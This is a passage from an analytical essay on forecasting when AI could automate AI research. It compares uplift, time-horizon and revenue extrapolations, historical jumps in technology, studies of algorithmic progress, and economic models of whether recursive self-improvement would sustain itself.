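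The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the amount above 1 is AI's contribution. The time to the Automated Coder is

months = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)].

With Kokotajlo's numbers, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

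| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The date depends little on the required uplift, which is an advantage over time horizons, but it depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The estimates from these two sources alone give dates for the Automated Coder ranging from September 2027 to spring 2030.

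The doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, the uplift above 1x, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors raised this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

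The employees may well have overestimated their uplift, but Kokotajlo argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. A bigger problem is that the first survey's figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the second's is a geometric mean. The result is also very sensitive to the first figure because that figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift had been 1.5x rather than 1.25x, AI's contribution would have doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two, before any correction for the unusually good model.

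A commenter on the August post asked why a large speedup would make a company willing to fire its engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding work instantly, and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. The company then codes 20 times as fast, but coding stops if the people leave. So a 20x uplift doesn't necessarily mean the Automated Coder has arrived.

The group's full model deals with this by assuming that the curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do eventually passes 100%. If the curve leveled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important tasks better, which the group considers unrealistic. The assumption is plausible for coding, but the uplift data can't confirm it until AI is doing nearly everything.

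### The revenue method and the agreement between methods

The third method uses revenue. Lifland and his co-authors relate the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected growth to slow soon, so they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, and then guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

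Revenue is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it is difficult to guess how much revenue would correspond to self-improving AI. If the guess is ten times too low, the forecast is 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue also depends on things other than the AI's ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident, saying that the group had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the three methods are less independent than they look, because the same three people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland also looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

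The methods also share most of their calculations. Each one sets the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the same model then estimates when AI will reach that level. If companies build data centers more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. The agreement between the dates shows that the group's guesses are consistent with one another, but it doesn't rule out a mistake they share.

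Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Lifland made his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He lowered this to 60% because progress might come to depend on how trustworthy AI's work is, which might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

### The dates after November 2026

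In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone that would make human researchers obsolete, would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

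The main reason for the change was METR's report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

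The group then tried several ways of extending the new data:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
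| Self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. When a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that seems to have happened, progress may be unusually fast, or the measurement or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the measurement assumes that progress is unusually fast and that the model is otherwise sound. The remaining simulations tend to be those in which AI was already accelerating sharply. When the group also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later. The group looked for reasons its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

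A figure near the bottom of METR's range, which starts at 1.3x, would have been much closer to the August model's prediction. AI's contribution to the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

The simpler extrapolations don't use the filtered simulations but still give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They share some company data, though, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the dates dramatically. Lifland's dates moved a long way in seven months, from the Automated Coder in mid-2030 to something more capable in 2027.

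### Error bars and human times

METR's measurements are least certain for the best models, which matter most for a forecast. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a horizon of almost any greater length. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR's longer tasks should help, but testing them on people is expensive.

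The trend across many models is more reliable than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

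ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished them faster than typical engineers. If so, those tasks would take typical engineers longer than METR recorded, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows. That would strengthen the case for early dates.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks aren't much like real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, whoever does the task works alone, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. When METR ranked its tasks by how messy they were, no model it had then tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin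 also objects that METR based its human completion times on a small and unrepresentative group.

Models have improved greatly since then, and METR has added more open-ended tasks. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

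Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, Redwood thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A forecaster who extends a time horizon trend therefore has to say which tasks it applies to.

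### Naam's objection

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* finds a much wider gap, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At Google, AI could complete tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success. The figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

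Part of this gap depends on whose time is measured. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but an expert who already knows the area may be up to ten times as fast. If the whole tenfold difference applies here, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold, close to Redwood's estimate. But a company deciding whether to replace its researchers would compare AI with those experts, so the shorter figures are more relevant to that decision.

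How much the gap delays self-improving AI depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would add only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. The delay to the forecast could be even shorter, because a forecaster who knew about the gap may already have allowed for it when choosing the required horizon.

Naam's more important claim is that horizons are growing much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Going from 16 minutes to a working year requires about 13 doublings, which would take just under four years at 3.6 months each. If real-world horizons double every eight months instead, it would take more than eight and a half years.

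The evidence for slow growth depends partly on requiring an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two- to four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October. At these lower success rates, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam may be right that AI is becoming reliable on short tasks only slowly, even while its chances on long ones improve quickly. The long tasks may matter more to a company that can easily check the results and discard failures, but Naam's measure is the better guide for research whose mistakes are serious or hard to notice.

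### What extrapolation assumes about new ideas

All of these extrapolations assume that useful ideas will keep coming at about the same rate and will help about as much as before. The past rate depended on rapidly growing budgets, which paid for more researchers and larger experiments. If spending grows more slowly, ideas may arrive more slowly too, even if no particular insight is missing. Automation could have the opposite effect if AI starts to produce good ideas itself. The simple uplift model includes neither effect, while the full model includes changes in computing power, human labor and automation.

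Someone who holds the insight view can accept the uplift calculation and still expect a later date. Suppose a forecaster's median is May 2028 if current methods are enough, but they see a 30% chance that current methods are not enough. The chance of an Automated Coder by then is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%, plus the small chance that someone finds the missing idea and puts it to use in time. The same forecaster might reasonably see a much higher chance that current methods are not enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also needs research taste.

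## Whether past progress came steadily or in jumps

If past progress came from many small improvements rather than a few rare ideas, it is safer to assume that useful ideas will keep arriving at about the same rate. Researchers have looked for jumps in AI and in older technologies.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend an advance came. For example, if a score had been rising by 2 points a year and a new machine raised it from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend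 was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Even so, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in a typical trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused all of the large robust jumps. Nuclear weapons come closest to the popular picture of a breakthrough. They used a newly discovered physical process, and their energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives. A ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of its trend. The year before, a related material had worked at a temperature that theory seemed to rule out. Other jumps needed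 no great discovery. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building it was a good idea.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far without stopping. When one did, in 1919, the record improved by as much as it would have in about 350 years at the earlier rate. Grace argues that people could have foreseen a similar jump, which came with the first intercontinental missile flight in 1957, by watching the speed and range of rockets. Self-improving AI could arrive this way too. If people still have to do one essential part of the research, AI may speed the work up only modestly until it can do that part as well.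 A forecaster who tracked AI's progress on that part separately would have some warning.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on what one measures and how one projects the earlier trend. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, carried short messages at a speed about 2,000 years ahead of trend, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The size of the steamship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend if one assumed exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one allowed for accelerating growth. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends.

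AI Impacts examined two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump in either equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The image-recognition data include AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 drew much of the field to deep learning. AlexNet was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on two years of data. So an idea can transform a field without producing a ten-year jump. That threshold is also too high here, because an advance that brought self-improving AI forward by three years would matter a great deal.

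Grace's most useful finding for forecasters is that growth changed speed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should expect faster progress after a jump, rather than a return to the old trend.

### How much of AI's progress came from a few ideas

Researchers usually measure improvements in AI methods by the computing power they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, its gain is 10x. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That averages 2.8x a year, and forecasters often treat it as a steady trend.

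In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced the gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than 2x. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overstated the total. The product predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

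They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. It was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gave these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x | 16% |
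| All other changes included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain. The second row is the change from the 2020 "Kaplan" rule, which put most extra computing power into larger models, to the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increased model size and data equally.

These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and changing the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Another way of varying the slopes gives totals from 17x to more than 2 million x. The two big changes still account for most of the total in each case, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more robust than any of the multipliers. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality and left it out of the total.

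They also show how a single idea can look like a steady stream of ideas. A series of ever-larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts gains about 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2x. The yearly gain over LSTMs appears because rising budgets increase the benefit of an idea from 2017. A forecaster who extended that trend would be assuming that budgets will keep rising.

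Epoch AI's 2026 response, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepts that the benefit of some ideas grows with scale, but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. It also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training budgets, which is easier to explain by better data than by an old idea used at larger scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They paired published model designs with public collections of training text, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025, and compared the trained models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were also small, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models.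 The result doesn't conflict with the Transformer's large share, because their starting point, GPT-2, was already a Transformer. Together the two studies suggest that one very large idea in 2017 was followed by years in which people mostly got better at collecting and filtering text. That later work resembles what Anthropic describes as the normal course of research, and AI can do a lot of it by trying one filter after another.

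The research group Forethought thinks progress may have been even more concentrated than Gundlach and colleagues found. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grows with scale, reaching 7x in one and 20x in the other, instead of staying at 2x. It adds that such ideas become easier to notice as budgets grow. On a small budget, a badly built Transformer would have performed about as well as a well-tuned LSTM, but on a 2026 budget the Transformer would easily win. If the benefit of the next important idea also grows with scale, spending more on computing power makes someone more likely to find it.

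Even the average speed of progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of how long the computing power needed for a given result takes to halve, which are 8, 6 and 7.5 months. It argues that they agree by coincidence, since two are for training a model and one is for running it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best methods improve about 9x a year, with a range from 3x to 40x.

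According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. About 13 improvements of 1.2x multiply to 10x. A company that finds dozens of small improvements a year would therefore see fairly smooth progress, with an occasional jump.

### Reasoning models

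The clearest recent step came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the training compute. Results for other models and tests ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central figure of about 10x. In Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from training the model to reason and half from letting it think for longer. The estimates rest on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each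 reasoning model came from.

AI was already improving very fast. If methods improved 2.8x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and training budgets grew 4.1x a year, effective compute was growing almost twelvefold a year. At that rate, even a 100x gain was worth less than two years of ordinary progress. A tenfold gain was worth about 11 months, so AI Impacts would not have counted it as a jump.

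The change in speed mattered more. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three: its own index (the ECI), METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. The best fit was two separate lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. This matches the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training for, but it also had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

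It is hard to say whether this was a discrete insight. Within a few months, companies increased reinforcement learning, let models think for longer and trained them to write out their reasoning, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects. Curves that speed up smoothly also fit individual measures almost as well as a sudden break does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, months before o1 came out, although this date is imprecise because it rests on only a few models.

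The idea also depended on earlier progress. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that a model sometimes achieves. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to succeed now and then. On this account, the insight was necessary but would have achieved little several years earlier, before larger models and better data had made those occasional successes possible.

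Epoch AI found the acceleration by fitting curves afterward and names nobody who forecast it. The participants in the 2022 tournament evidently didn't expect it, since they gave AI less than a 10% chance of the mathematics olympiad result it achieved in 2025. Todd recalls many people saying at the time that AI training had hit a wall. Nobody could have used Epoch AI's best-fitting description in advance, because its second line can't be fitted without data from reasoning models.

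A forecaster who extended the older trend would have correctly predicted that scores would rise, but would have expected each score too late. With progress two to three times as fast, a score that the old trend predicted for one year after the break arrived six to eight months early. A score predicted for six years after the break would arrive three to four years early, even without counting the initial step. Extending the old trend was therefore good enough for predicting next year's scores but poor for predicting the distant milestones on which forecasts of self-improving AI depend. Forecasters could correct the error once they had a few reasoning models to plot.

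One unusual model can also look like another acceleration. In spring 2026, Anthropic's own version of the ECI suggested that its Mythos model had made six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanation was an unusually large training run or chance, and proposed watching whether Mythos reached a time horizon of six hours at 80% success. METR measured just over three hours. Later evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up since October 2025 comes from many more measurements.

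### Forecasting a missing idea

Someone who thinks self-improving AI needs a new idea can still forecast its arrival with a hazard rate, here the chance per year of finding the idea. If the rate is h and stays constant, the chance of finding the idea within t years is

1 − e^(−ht).

At 10% a year, the chance within two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The median wait is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.10, which is 6.9 years.

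If AI needs two ideas, and researchers can't start looking for the second until they have the first, the chance of having both becomes

1 − e^(−ht)(1 + ht).

The median wait is then 16.8 years, more than twice as long, and the chance within two years falls to 2%.

The rate may also rise. If growing research effort doubles the rate every two years, it reaches 20% after two years and 40% after four, and the median wait for one idea is only about 3.5 years.

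| Assumption | Median wait | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, 10% a year | 6.9 years | 18% |
| Two ideas, one after the other | 16.8 years | 2% |
| Two ideas, sought at the same time | 12.3 years | 3% |
| One idea, rate doubling every two years | 3.5 years | 25% |
| Two ideas in sequence, rate doubling every two years | 5.5 years | 3% |

Two people can agree that an idea is missing and still have median forecasts 13 years apart, because one expects a single missing idea and rapidly growing effort while the other expects two missing ideas and steady effort. Doubling the effort may not double the rate of discovery, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. All of these figures cover only the time until discovery, and developers would still have to make the idea work at scale.

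### Where a rate could come from

The 10% is only an example, and it's hard to get a much better number from history. If we count the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reasoning models, there were three major insights between 2012 and 2024, or 23% a year, which gives a median wait of three years. Counting only the Transformer gives 8% a year and a median wait of nine years. Both counts include whichever ideas turned out to be important, while the forecast is about one particular idea that researchers may have been missing all along. AI Impacts found large robust jumps at a much lower rate, 0.1% per trend per year, which would mean a median wait of about 700 years. But that average covers periods as remote as the building of the pyramids, and a missing idea needn't cause a jump that large, which would put AI a century ahead of trend.

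Another approach uses only the length of the wait so far. Laplace's rule of succession says that after N failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts by applying it to AGI. He counts each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research is widely held to have begun, as one failed attempt. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was

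1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82) = 1 − 65/82 ≈ 20%.

With 70 failures by the end of 2026, the rule gives a 1.4% chance of success in 2027 and a 12% chance by 2036. Its median further wait is now 71 years, because it is always one year longer than the wait so far.

Davidson rejects this simple version because in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes, 91% within ten. He replaces the 50% with a much lower figure, centrally 1 in 300, based on how long people took to achieve other ambitious goals in science and technology and to settle well-known mathematical conjectures. Each year without AGI adds one to the 300, so after 64 such years the chance for the next year was 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%.

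Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years. Because both were growing quickly, the same period contained more attempts, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted by research and 15% when he counted by computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He calls the judgments behind these numbers highly subjective.

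The method is now only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become, so it treats 2026 as just another year without AGI. It also estimates the wait for AGI as a whole, while someone who holds the insight view wants to estimate the wait for whatever is still missing. Davidson did consider AGI as a series of goals, but this hardly changed his result for 2036 because he made no assumption about how many had already been met. Long waits can also end abruptly when research methods change. At the start of 2026, Laplace's rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being proved that year, based only on how long it had gone unproved.

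### What history implies for the two views

The history of AI mostly supports the view that progress follows steady trends. Even important ideas such as AlexNet and reasoning models moved AI ahead by at most a few years, and forecasters who extended trends usually erred by expecting too little progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the frontier progress in models without reasoning to an almost 5,000-fold growth in training budgets, and budgets are easier to forecast than new ideas.

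History also supports the insight view's claim that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. It gives less support for expecting a long wait, because larger budgets made the Transformer's advantage easier to see and better models made reinforcement learning work. A forecaster who thinks an idea is missing should therefore probably assume a discovery rate that rises with computing power.

For near dates, the assumed rate of finding a missing idea matters less than whether an idea is missing at all. The forecaster who sees a 30% chance that current methods are not enough for an Automated Coder has a median of May 2028 if they are enough, 21 months after the forecast. That makes the chance of getting there with current methods by May 2028 35%, or half of 70%. At 10% a year, the chance of finding one missing idea in that time is 16%, which adds at most 5 percentage points. At 20% a year, it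 adds at most 9. Over ten years the rate matters much more, because the chance of finding the idea is 63% at 10% a year and 86% at 20%, but only about 12% by Laplace's rule.

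## Models of whether the feedback loop would sustain itself

The forecasts so far give dates for when AI could do the work of AI researchers, but even a correct date would leave open whether progress would then keep accelerating. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because good ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Progress could also become self-reinforcing while people still do part of the work.

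Full automation would probably speed up research at once, since a company would go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. The economic models are mostly about whether, after that first speedup, each improvement would make the next one come sooner without any more people or chips.

### The returns to research effort

Most of these models adapt a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

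dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured, for example, by how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. The exponent λ reflects how much more gets done when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

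Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who do 2^λ times as much work. But each further percentage improvement now takes 2^β times as much work as before. So every time software quality doubles, the pace of progress changes by a factor of

2^λ ÷ 2^β = 2^(λ−β).

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, each takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

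Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 9 and 18 months. If r is 2, they take 3.2 and 2.3 months, and the model gives infinitely good software after about 15 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. The usual view is that growth could follow the curve until it reached some limit the model leaves out.

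If r were below 1, better software couldn't keep up the pace of improvement by itself. AI would still improve, because companies would still be buying more chips, which is a large part of why AI improves now.

### Estimates of r and what they imply

The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

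Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Language models use "residual connections", an idea that drew heavily on computer vision, but the count for language models leaves out the people who developed that idea. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant.

They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r is

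1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is just below 1, but the method leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Counting those researchers would probably raise the figure, because academic research has grown more slowly.

Chan and colleagues used the averages from the paper-based method, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to work out how fast progress could accelerate. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assumed, progress would become ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

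The calculation assumes that r stays at this level while software becomes several hundred times as efficient, and that nothing else slows progress. The result is also sensitive to λ and to the starting pace, which is uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard theory puts λ at 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models directly and finds software gains of anywhere from 2x to 400x a year, though these comparisons rest on little data. That range would put the tenfold speedup about 5 to 45 months after full automation. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate gain from adding millions of researchers.

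They also list reasons why r itself could be wrong. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger budgets, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out post-training and better tools, which would make r too low.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as one of two main obstacles, along with the time it takes to train each new model. It suggests that better software would help by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, experiments will grow with that model,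 and the company won't be able to run any more of them than before.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They based their estimates on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, and an explosion is possible if r is also above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

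Two models gave opposite answers about whether extra researchers can substitute for computing power. The model that counted raw computing power estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. The model that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run estimated −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

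Whitfill and Wu had estimates of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and the computing power used for training, but only 27 yearly observations. They had no real data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't secure either, since the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently in one check.

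Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case in which researchers can partly replace computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the relevant value of r is a third as large. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then become 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop fades. So the most cited evidence for an explosion depends on researchers being able to do without more computing power.

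Whether the feedback loop would sustain itself may depend on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so small tests would have understated it. Predictions would improve only if AI researchers got steadily better at extrapolating. If small tests are useful but never become more useful, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an intelligence explosion don't change.

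### Tasks that resist automation

The calculation of r assumes that AI does all the work, so no essential task has to wait for people. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has measured which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a partial bottleneck could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part a thousand times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress speeds up while that part improves, then slows down. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making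 finished models run faster, and less with new model designs. A company that reports a burst of AI-driven progress should therefore say which parts of the work the gains came from.

### Data

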